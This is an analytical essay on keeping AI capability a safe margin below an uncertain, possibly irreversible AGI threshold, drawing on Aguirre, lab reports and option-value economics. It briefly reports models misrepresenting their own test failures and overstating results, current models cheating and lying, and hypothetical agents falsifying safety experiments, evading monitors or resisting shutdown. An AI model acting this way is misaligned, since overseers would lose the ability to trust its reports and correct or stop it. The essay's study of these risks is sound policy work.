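# Keeping AI capabilities a safe margin below a possibly irreversible AGI threshold

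## The principle and the argument for it

The safe-margin principle is a proposed rule that developers should stop making general-purpose AI more capable some distance short of human-level general intelligence, because crossing that point might be irreversible and nobody knows exactly where it is.

Suppose there were an agreed scale of general capability, and the best estimate put the dangerous level at 100. (No such scale exists, and the numbers are only for illustration.) The estimate could be off by 20 points, and tests of a finished model might miss another 10 points of ability, so governments and companies agree to stop at 70. A company whose best model scores 65 then plans a larger one and forecasts a score of 80. Under the rule, it may not start the training run, even if it promises to monitor the model closely. It may still make the 65-point model more reliable and cheaper to run,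 and build specialised systems for protein design or speech recognition.

### Terms

In this example, 100 is the best estimate of the *threshold*, the level of capability at which the feared and possibly irreversible change becomes possible. People can only estimate the threshold, but they choose the *action level*, here 70, at which developers must stop or prove safety. The *margin of safety* is the distance between the action level and the best estimate of the threshold, here 30 points. If the margin is large enough, nothing terrible should happen at 70, so the fact that nothing does is no objection to stopping there.

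A *capability limit* is a rule that keeps any system above a given capability level from existing. A *safeguard* is a control on a system that already exists, such as monitoring, restricted access or an off switch. The principle concerns capability limits, and much of the dispute over it is about how far safeguards could replace them.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. *Superintelligence* far exceeds the best humans, or whole human organisations, at nearly all of it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Definitions of AGI and superintelligence vary. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a somewhat higher bar for AGI, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*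 (2023) uses "superintelligence" for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

The principle places the threshold at or near AGI. This is a claim about the world rather than a definition, and the threshold could come before or after AGI. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a reason to think it could come earlier. An AI system does not have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous, only to surpass enough of them.

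### From 2023 to the present

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) makes the fullest case for stopping short. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, argues in six steps that humanity should not build "superhuman general-purpose AI". First, expert-level and superhuman systems might be only a few years away. Second, their risks range from social upheaval to human extinction. Third, weaker systems can supply nearly all the benefits people really want. Fourth, the remaining benefits can wait until someone shows the stronger systems to be safe, whereas there is very unlikely to be a way back once those systems exist. Fifth, the risks of weaker systems are manageable with good governance. Sixth, a halt is feasible, chiefly through limits on computing power.

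Aguirre raises uncertainty about the threshold after the six steps, when he asks why the halt should come now and not a few models later. He answers that "we don't really know how far we can let AI advance" before the loss of control becomes unstoppable, and that the threshold could be the next generation of systems or the one after. So the margin began as a reply to an objection. In the longer *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), it appears in a footnote that invokes a precautionary principle on where exactly to stop.

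The later essay also raised the limit. In 2023 the limit excluded systems that compete with human experts. By 2025 the prohibition covered only superintelligence and what Aguirre calls "full" AGI, which combines autonomy, generality and intelligence and performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level. Aguirre points out that no single human meets that standard. Governments would manage systems at ordinary expert level instead of prohibiting them. A limit below AGI in the ordinary sense is therefore stricter than the 2025 proposal and closer to the 2023 one. There may be good reasons for the change, since the systems of 2025 had so far proved manageable. But if advocates raise the limit each time the most capable systems get near it, they will never have a safety margin.

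The frontier has since moved much closer to the threshold. Pachocki describes models that operate computers, carry out research projects and are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that an upgraded OpenAI model began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics one after another. Anyone who wants a margin below AGI has to decide now where to set it, and may find little room left.

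### The argument

Stated as premises, the case runs as follows.

1. There is a level of general capability beyond which humans may lose control of AI.
2. Crossing that level may be irreversible.
3. Its position is uncertain, and so are the measurements of how near current systems are to it.
4. Nobody can rely on safeguards above it.
5. The losses from crossing it far exceed the losses from stopping short.

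Therefore the limit must sit below the threshold, by enough to absorb the uncertainty.

Each premise does a different job, and the easiest way to see which is to take it away.

The argument for a safety margin assumes that humans may lose control of AI above some level of capability. Without that premise, misuse, fraud and lost jobs would remain, but those call for ordinary regulation and give no particular reason to stop at one level of capability. Aguirre's reasons for the premise don't require AI to be malicious. One is speed and complexity. He imagines a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than the executive does, and asks whether that person could keep up. Another is competition. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the web version of a chapter of the 2025 essay, argues that executives and military commanders will hand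 more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do, until the human role shrinks to approving what the system recommends.

These grounds are much stronger for superintelligence than for AGI. The same chapter concedes that expert-level AI, even autonomous, might be manageable, because the world already more or less copes with many clever people who have their own plans. The case for placing the limit below AGI therefore also depends on the claim that AI would not stay at human level for long. Developers would compete to go further, users would be under pressure to keep up, and AGI could design its own successors. Aguirre grants that this progression is "not a law of nature" and that people might still curtail it, especially if a few parties held AGI and felt no pressure to race. This progression is probably the most contestable step in the argument. Someone who thinks the world could hold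 AI at human level has a reason to put the limit higher, between AGI and superintelligence.

**Irreversibility.** Most technologies improve by trial and error, as people learn why one design failed and make the next one better. If humans could cross the threshold, notice, and retreat, AI could develop in the same way, and the argument would support only careful staged testing. Aguirre doubts that they could retreat, partly for ordinary reasons. Once a company has deployed a system and others have matched it, rolling back that level of capability is extremely hard. Even an unreleased system that cost a fortune to build creates pressure to use it and a temptation to steal it. The premise is only that crossing *may* be irreversible, which is much easier to defend than a claim that it would be.

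**Uncertainty.** The argument calls for a margin below the threshold, not just a limit at it, because developers are unsure where the threshold is and how close their systems are to it. The Free Press Journal summarises figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Powerful new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once the figure fell below 0.8, and Pachocki stressed that this had not been obvious beforehand. Although he has unusually good access to the evidence, he does not know which further abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where he expects more, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

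**Unreliable safeguards.** The first premise already covers safeguards under the word "control". This premise adds that developers cannot show in advance that a safeguard will work on systems stronger than any they have tested. If they could, they would have no need to stay below the threshold once the safeguard was finished. Current experience gives the premise some support. OpenAI checks how its models behave in new situations mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki reports that the company is less able to rely on this method as models improve, though he thinks the difficulties are not necessarily insurmountable.

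**Unequal losses.** The other four premises describe a danger, and this one says how much people should give up to avoid it. Let *p* be the probability that the threshold lies at or below some level of capability, *L* the loss from crossing it, and *G* the gain from having AI of that level now instead of later. Treating the two outcomes as a simple bet, going to that level is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

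The size of the margin depends on the ratio of the loss to the gain as well as on the uncertainty about the threshold. If the loss and the gain are equal, the right-hand side is one half, so developers may continue until they are as likely as not to have crossed the threshold. That point is roughly the best estimate of where the threshold lies, so the margin is zero. If the loss is 999 times the gain, developers must stop once the probability of having crossed reaches one in a thousand, which happens far below the best estimate unless that estimate is very precise.

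Aguirre thinks the ratio is large because waiting forfeits little. If AGI offers a benefit that nothing else can, almost everyone can still have that benefit later, once there is a safe way to build AGI. *Engineering the future*, another chapter of the 2025 essay Keep The Future Human, acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". People who die in the meantime never get the benefit, so *G* is not small in absolute terms, but the premise compares it with the permanent loss of human control and possibly with extinction.

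Even if all five premises are true, it does not follow that anyone could enforce such a limit. Aguirre rightly made feasibility a step in his own argument. If some developers stop and others continue, those who stopped give up the benefits of continuing and the world crosses the threshold anyway.

### Three rules that resemble it

**A ban on superintelligence only.** In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban would presumably still let developers build AGI that people could control. Whether that is good enough depends on whether AGI would stay at human level. If it would quickly become superintelligence, the last practical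 place to stop is below AGI, and the ban takes effect too late. If AI can stay at human level, the ban gives the same protection while giving up much less.

A pause of fixed length ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as reported in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Such delays give safety work time to catch up, but they set no ceiling on capability, and Amodei does not want one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Capping the yearly growth of capability at the frontier, one idea in OpenAI's 2023 statement, also sets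 no ceiling, because AI would still reach any given level eventually.

**Building it once the safeguards are ready.** This is the nearest of the three and has the most support inside the industry. Pachocki proposes that companies commit to common limits and hold to them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone (do Rosario, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, 2026). Unlike a ceiling below AGI, the companies' limits would eventually allow superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the same month, the limits rise as confidence in the safeguards grows, and the question is how far superintelligence should exceed people.

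Aguirre would also let development past the threshold resume, preferably on provable guarantees of safety, so neither rule has to be permanent. The two rules differ over what counts as ready to proceed. Conditional development can allow the next, stronger model once a safeguard passes its tests on today's models. A defender of the margin would reply that those tests all took place below the threshold, and that a system above it may be the first one able to defeat the safeguard.

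## What the threshold is and whether it has been crossed

The argument for a margin starts from the claim that humans may lose control of AI beyond some level of general capability, but it doesn't specify that level. There are at least four candidates: AI that does most cognitive work as well as people do; AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence; AI that carries out AI research without people; and AI that can defeat its overseers. A superintelligence would pass all four, which may be why people often treat them as one. Current systems are closer to some of these thresholds than to others, and a company could truthfully say that its best model was below one and above another.

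### Four candidates

**Human-level work** is the ordinary meaning of AGI. The natural test is whether employers would accept a system's results on most kinds of cognitive work that they pay people to do. Aguirre sees two problems. People differ so much at any given task that there is no single human level, and AI's abilities are so uneven that a system can be far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. The threshold therefore depends on which people and tasks the test's writer chooses. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, sets the threshold at the level of most human experts but counts only intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, which leaves out most whole jobs.

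Aguirre argues that people could lose control of software that only matches human skill because, unlike the billions of human minds already in the world, it would not tire, would run faster on more computing power, and could copy itself along with everything it had learned. Its overseers would then be like the chief executive in his example, whose staff works too fast to follow.

Aguirre prefers to define AGI as the combination of **autonomy, generality and intelligence**. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is highly competent but narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions is general, but a person has to act on the answers. A self-driving car acts alone, but only on the road. If a system lacks one of the three properties, people keep some control over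 it, because it cannot leave its domain, needs a person to carry out its plans, or can be outthought. A system crosses the threshold when it has all three at the level of the best humans, because people then have none of these means of control. This definition explains the danger better than "human level" does, but it is hard to turn into a test because Aguirre offers no scale for any of the three properties.

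The threshold of **AI research without people** reflects a different worry, that AI will improve faster than anyone can respond. In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line: no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) followed with two more precise thresholds, which came out of a two-day workshop of 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policy. A company crosses the lower one when giving up its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. AI crosses the higher one when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the training compute of the leading developers and the help of at most a handful of people with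 generic technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

Clymer and colleagues describe how crossing each threshold could weaken human control. Once agents do most of the research, agents with unintended goals could plant harmful material in training data, falsify safety experiments, fail to report bad behaviour in the models they grade, or use the company's computers for unauthorised projects. Past the higher threshold, dangerous abilities could appear inside a company before any government knew of them, and a stolen or escaped copy could keep improving by itself. These dangers don't depend on AI being able to do unrelated jobs, such as teaching a class or running a hospital.

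**Defeating the overseers** is the most direct candidate for the threshold. A system crosses this line when it could evade monitoring, resist correction or prevent its own shutdown if it tried. Better monitoring by the overseers raises the line, and connecting AI to more of the world lowers it. The Hornet, a business newsletter whose author also researches AGI, argues on the same basis that AI is not yet an existential risk because no model has the reach to endanger humanity. It says the real danger is that people will provide that reach by connecting AI to weapons and critical infrastructure. The drawback of using this threshold is that nobody can safely find it by watching a system cross it.

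### Three hard cases

The candidate thresholds give different results when a system's abilities are uneven, when it consists of many parts, or when someone can easily change what it can do. The table gives a verdict for each combination.

| Candidate | Superhuman at mathematics, weak at open-ended judgement | Large team of agents, each below human level | Passive model that receives tools |
|---|---|---|---|
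| Human-level work | Not crossed | Crossed if the team counts as one system and its joint work is good enough | Perhaps crossed, since many jobs require action |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Not crossed | Crossed if the team works unsupervised across many fields at expert level | Crossed if only autonomy was missing |
| AI research without people | Unclear | Crossed if the team can also choose its own direction | Impossible without tools, possible with them |
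| Defeating the overseers | Perhaps crossed, through hacking | Perhaps crossed, through sheer volume | Much more likely with tools |

Current models resemble the lopsided mathematician. The Hornet reports that an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Such a system could not replace most employees. Poor judgement may hinder it less if it acts against its overseers, because finding a flaw in a computer system is more like mathematics than management, in that an attempt either works or doesn't. According to The Hornet, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, which is for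 models that can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit well-protected systems unaided. But keeping control for months after a break-in would presumably take the judgement that such a system lacks.

Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* gives each capability its own dimension, so the danger is a region of the resulting space where certain abilities occur together. This describes the case better than a single scale does. Suppose, for illustration, that a system becomes dangerous when it scores above 80 in both hacking and long-range planning. A system with scores of 98 and 66 is outside the region, and one with 82 and 82 is inside it. Both average 82, so a limit on the average would treat them alike. If Mateusz is right, an action level has to restrict combinations of abilities or be set low enough on the general scale to exclude every dangerous combination.

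A limit on AI capability should apply to the strongest team of agents that someone could assemble from a model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days, and produced a working operating system. Nothing suggests that those subagents were below human level at programming, but a test of any single agent would have missed what the team could do. Adding agents does not fix every weakness, because copies of a model are likely to share its blind spots and AI is often a poor judge of AI work. When the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tried AI judges in place of human evaluators on freelance projects, the score for one OpenAI model came out almost three times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI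 agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A large team might therefore produce more work than its overseers can check well before it could replace a good department.

Tools create a similar problem. Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive systems, which give information and leave the action to the user, to autonomous agents, and notes that a software wrapper can turn a language model into an agent. Mateusz therefore distinguishes the model from the joint system, whose overall capability is what matters and can grow with added software or shrink with added monitoring. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as a model that operates a computer and a browser, fills in forms, installs software and fixes problems that appear on the screen. Without those tools, the same trained network can do little more than talk. Adding tools is far cheaper than training a model, so a rule that approved the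 passive version would not prevent the agent for long. The rule has to be based on the most capable agent that others could build from the model.

### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Khaama Press' *Nvidia Chief* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and that users should decide for themselves. According to The Hornet, Brockman also conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and not a single threshold. Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang has an obvious interest in making that claim. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had announced AGI before, had recently called the term effectively meaningless,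 and used the same post to call for 400,000 more of his company's processors.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models more as an employer would. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, which tested six models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. People graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

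A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

This is good evidence against the claim that AI can replace capable staff across most cognitive work, but "none on any task" makes the result sound worse for AI than it is. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If testers remove each task that AI masters, the models will always fail whatever remains. The tasks also come from a single research organisation. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 paid freelance projects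 in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder reports that the share of projects on which the best system matched professional work rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. The 16.1% result is from July 2026 and predates the current models.

Brockman and Huang spoke too soon, though perhaps not by much, if AGI means matching capable humans across most cognitive work. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would warn equipment sellers of coming public projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. He calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". The Hornet divides the term into four and concludes that AI has reached human level at reasoning, has a long way to go at acting in the world, and lacks both inner experience and the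 capacity for moral and social life. A system could escape human control without consciousness or morality, though both may matter for deciding what counts as AGI.

Whether a system is called AGI also tells us less about its danger than it seems to. Results on a work test depend heavily on a system's weakest skills, because one serious mistake can spoil an otherwise excellent report. A system trying to get past its overseers could use its strongest skills and choose when to act. It could therefore fail every task at Epoch and still be dangerous, or pass them all and still be controllable.

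### How near AI is to doing its own research

At least one company has probably crossed the lower threshold of Clymer and colleagues. If output is proportional to staff, laying off half of the researchers would halve output. Giving up agents that multiply output by *m* would reduce it by 1 − 1/*m*, which is more than half whenever *m* is above 2. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, and their median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model multiplied their output by about 4, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At that level, losing the agents would reduce output by three quarters. Anthropic thinks the true multiplier was somewhat lower, and people tend to overestimate this kind of gain. But it would have to be below 2 to change the conclusion, and the models have improved since the poll.

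Anthropic's data suggest that the gap between AI doing most of the work and AI doing it without people is largely one of judgement about which problems to work on, which results to trust, and when to give up. The company studied 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whose next step was better. Mythos Preview's step was judged better 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

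The evidence from whole projects is conflicting. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and recovered about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

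Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) is evidence to the contrary. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The contrast may be partly due to the different standards used. The safety agents were compared with one week's work by two people, while Epoch's models had to match a method already shown to work, which most human researchers would also fail to do. Still, AI would have to invent such methods to build its successors alone.

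Two statements from Google DeepMind are hard to reconcile. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. He may have used the term loosely to mean AI that helps people build its successors. It may also be that progress gets harder as models improve, and help from AI keeps the pace steady. Neither statement describes *full* recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part.

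The situation at OpenAI seems similar. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, and an intern works under direction. Given all this evidence, AI most likely now does a large share of AI research but still depends on people to direct it.

### What to do about a line already crossed

If leading companies have already automated most of their research, the safe-margin principle could require them to reduce AI capabilities, keep them at their current level, or avoid crossing the next threshold.

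Going back below the threshold makes sense if crossing it created the danger and going back would remove it. Clymer and colleagues proposed their lower threshold as a deadline and did not claim that control ends there. By that point, developers should understand every safety-critical detail of how they train and test their models and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. A company that has missed the deadline could take work back from its agents until those measures are ready. Aguirre's account suggests an easy way to do this by removing the agents' autonomy while keeping their intelligence. That works for a model on the company's own computers, but not for one that anyone can download.

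Holding capabilities at their current level is the better response when nobody can tell whether the threshold already crossed was the dangerous one. The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety, because some harms would appear late. For example, if an agent had tampered with training data, the effects might appear only in the next model.

Defending the next line assumes that the last one was a poor candidate, and developers will always be tempted to think so after crossing a line without harm. They can resist that temptation by writing down in advance which lines matter and why. On the evidence above, human-level work is a weak choice, and was one before any model came close, because reaching it depends more on the skills a system lacks than on those it could use against people. The lines worth defending are AI research done without people and the ability to defeat overseers.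 But AI already does so much of the research that there may be less room below these lines than a safe margin needs. In that case, defending them means holding capabilities at their current level.

### The objection that there is no line

All four candidates may be mistaken because there may be no threshold. Capabilities and the work companies hand over to AI both grow gradually, and human control may weaken gradually too. Aguirre himself describes his levels of AI as points on continuous spectra, and fully autonomous self-improvement as the most drastic form of a feedback cycle that has already begun. If there is no threshold, there seems to be nothing to keep a margin from.

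A rule can set a limit even where there is no sharp threshold. Legislators limit how much alcohol drivers can have in their blood, although no particular amount turns a safe driver into a dangerous one. Let *B*(*c*) be the benefit of AI with capability *c*, and *R*(*c*) the expected loss from it. Developers should stop where further capability begins to add more to *R* than to *B*, a point that can exist even if both curves are smooth. Since nobody knows the shape of *R* very well, they should stop somewhat earlier to leave a margin for error.

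Smooth growth in a skill can also have abrupt effects. In Aguirre's example, a system must be about 97% reliable at each step to finish a 20-step task half the time, because every step has to go right. By the same arithmetic, a system that is 99% reliable per step could finish a 69-step task half the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable could finish a task of nearly 700 steps. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps can turn an assistant that needs constant checking into an agent that people leave alone for days. Anthropic reports that the length of software task that models can complete grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that.

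The point at which AI research no longer needs people may be the closest thing to a real threshold. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that a process can only go as fast as the parts that have not sped up allow. If people still do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster, and if they do a hundredth, at most a hundred times faster. Once they do none of it, human speed no longer limits research, and computing power becomes the main constraint. So automating the last few per cent of the work could change the pace of progress more than all the automation before it.

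The objection is right that any exact line for human-level work would be arbitrary. Its more serious challenge to the principle is that if people lose control gradually, they may notice early and regain it, provided that the early losses are visible and the steps reversible.

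## What makes a step irreversible and why that favours waiting

People who lose control of AI gradually can regain it only if they can undo the steps that led there. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way, but he also offers two narrower meanings. A step can take away flexibility that people will want later, or it can destroy something unique.

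Both kinds of irreversibility come in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that farmers have cleared. Someone can replant it, and the new forest may look the same, but its ecology will differ. For practical purposes, a step is irreversible if nobody could restore the earlier situation soon enough and cheaply enough for it to matter.

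### What people might be unable to undo

The clearest case is *informational*. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot find or recall the copies. Nor can a developer take back a training method that others have learned. This problem exists without AGI, since companies already publish the weights of capable models, but a published AGI could do skilled work for anyone who had a copy. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect companies to release highly capable models openly if governments regulate as lightly as they do now, and think this would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors. Governments could still limit the damage by restricting the chips that run such a model, though this would not remove the copies.

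*Social* irreversibility arises when people could switch AI systems off but depend on them too much to do so. Anthropic's researchers estimate that AI already accounts for most of their output. AGI would extend this dependence to most cognitive work. After some years, many of the people who once did that work would have retired, and few would have trained to replace them. A society could rebuild those skills, but slowly, and any country that tried it alone would fall behind the others.

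*Strategic* irreversibility means that a system resists shutdown or survives it. The reasons to expect this are mostly theoretical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) points out that an AI gets its goals from training rather than from developers writing them by hand, that nobody can reliably read or edit those goals, and that current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. A system with its own goals would have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it could achieve little once it was off. The misbehaviour of current models shows that today's training is unreliable, but it does not show that an AGI would try to keep power or that it would succeed.

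People can also cause strategic irreversibility. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, fear a stable global dictatorship, among other outcomes. Perfectly obedient AI might be enough to keep such a dictatorship in power.

Extinction is the *physical* kind of irreversibility, and the only kind without degrees. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive the wars, economic shocks and misuse that AI might bring as a tool. They expect extinction from AI that can permanently disempower people and might then kill them, either to prevent rival AIs or as a side effect of pursuing something else. They associate this danger with superintelligence, and want development to stop before AGI can automate AI research because superintelligence might follow quickly. The claim that it might follow quickly is the contestable step in both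 their argument and Aguirre's.

So AGI is most likely to bring the kinds of irreversibility that people could most easily survive. They still matter, because they make the worse kinds harder to prevent. If overseers discovered that a model was working against them, they could shut it down easily enough while it ran in one company's data centres. But if thousands of people held copies, and hospitals and banks could not operate without it, the overseers might fail to shut it down even if it did nothing to resist.

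### The value of keeping a choice open

The economics of such choices began with land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible development with uncertain consequences. They found that people who expect to learn more before their next decision should be less willing to commit themselves now, which is called the *irreversibility effect*. Preserving the land lets them use what they learn to decide whether to develop it, whereas once they have developed it, they can't act on bad news. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

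*Quasi-option value* measures what that flexibility is worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out with two periods. Let *B*(0, *θ*) be the later benefit of leaving the land alone and *B*(1, *θ*) that of developing it, where *θ* stands for whatever is still unknown. For someone who has not developed in the first period, the quasi-option value is

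E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}] − max{E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)]}.

In the first term, the owner learns *θ* and then picks the better course. In the second, the owner picks the course that is better on average, without knowing *θ*. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns *θ* can always ignore it. It also does not depend on a dislike of risk, because the formula compares only averages.

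Waiting is still not always the right choice, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to correct the misreading that it is. The value of flexibility is never negative, but waiting can still be worse on balance if immediate development brings enough benefit. Arrow and Fisher had already said that irreversibility counts against an action without ruling it out.

### A worked example

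Suppose that building AGI now yields 10 if it is safe and minus 1,000 if it is unsafe, and that the chance of it being unsafe is 0.5%. People can also wait one period. To account for what they lose by waiting, we use a discount factor of 0.9, so a benefit that arrives one period later is worth 90% as much.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 | 4.95 |
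| Wait, learn the truth, build only if safe | 0.9 × 0.995 × 10 | 8.955 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 0.9 × 4.95 | 4.455 |

Waiting is better than building now only if people learn something in the meantime. The learning is worth 8.955 − 4.455 = 4.5 to someone who has kept the choice open, and this is called the quasi-option value. Delay itself lowers the value by 4.95 − 4.455 = 0.495, so the net value of waiting is 4.5 − 0.495 = 4.005. Traeger (2014) separates the quasi-option value from the net value of waiting, which economists had often confused.

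A research programme can justify waiting even if it will probably fail. If it has a probability *q* of settling the question during the period, and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 4.455 + 4.5*q*, which exceeds 4.95 when *q* is above 11%.

The minus 1,000 in the example reflects the assumption that building an unsafe AGI cannot be undone. Suppose instead that people could sometimes shut down an unsafe AGI in time and lose only 20. Building now would then be better than waiting to learn the truth only if they could expect the shutdown to succeed more than about 82% of the time. So it is enough for the argument here that crossing the threshold *may* be irreversible. *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985) reaches the more general result that the possibility of later wanting to reverse a step and being unable to should affect how far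 people go at first.

The example also assumes that building now has a positive expected value. With these payoffs, it does only if the chance of disaster is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. At 2%, the expected value is minus 10.2, and nobody should build now, whether or not waiting brings any knowledge. Anyone who thinks the danger is that great can defend a ceiling without promising to learn anything, but the ceiling would then be permanent unless research one day gave people a reason to lift it. Someone who puts the danger at half a per cent can justify waiting only by what research might teach.

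### When expected learning does not favour caution

Arrow and Fisher's result is clearest when the choice is all or nothing, but developers more often choose how far to go. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives the general condition. Let *J*(*x*, *p*) be the best expected result people can achieve when they choose again, given a first step of size *x* and the beliefs *p* they hold by then. The slope of *J* with respect to *x* is the benefit of making the first step slightly larger. The prospect of better information makes the best first step smaller if that slope is concave in *p*, and larger if it is convex. If it is neither, the answer depends on the kind of information people expect.

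Better information spreads beliefs out. Some findings would push the estimate from 0.5% towards zero, and others would push it towards certainty. The average of a concave function falls when its inputs spread out, so a larger first step becomes less attractive on average.

In Epstein's simplest case, where the first choice fixes everything afterwards, the prospect of learning can only be a reason against committing. It also leads a planner to pave less farmland for highways. But it can have the opposite effect on savers. Although they cannot get back what they spend, savers who expect better information about investments may rationally spend more today, because they will manage the remainder better and can worry less about the future. In Epstein's model, this happens when their relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly they dislike proportional ups and downs in consumption, is above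 1.

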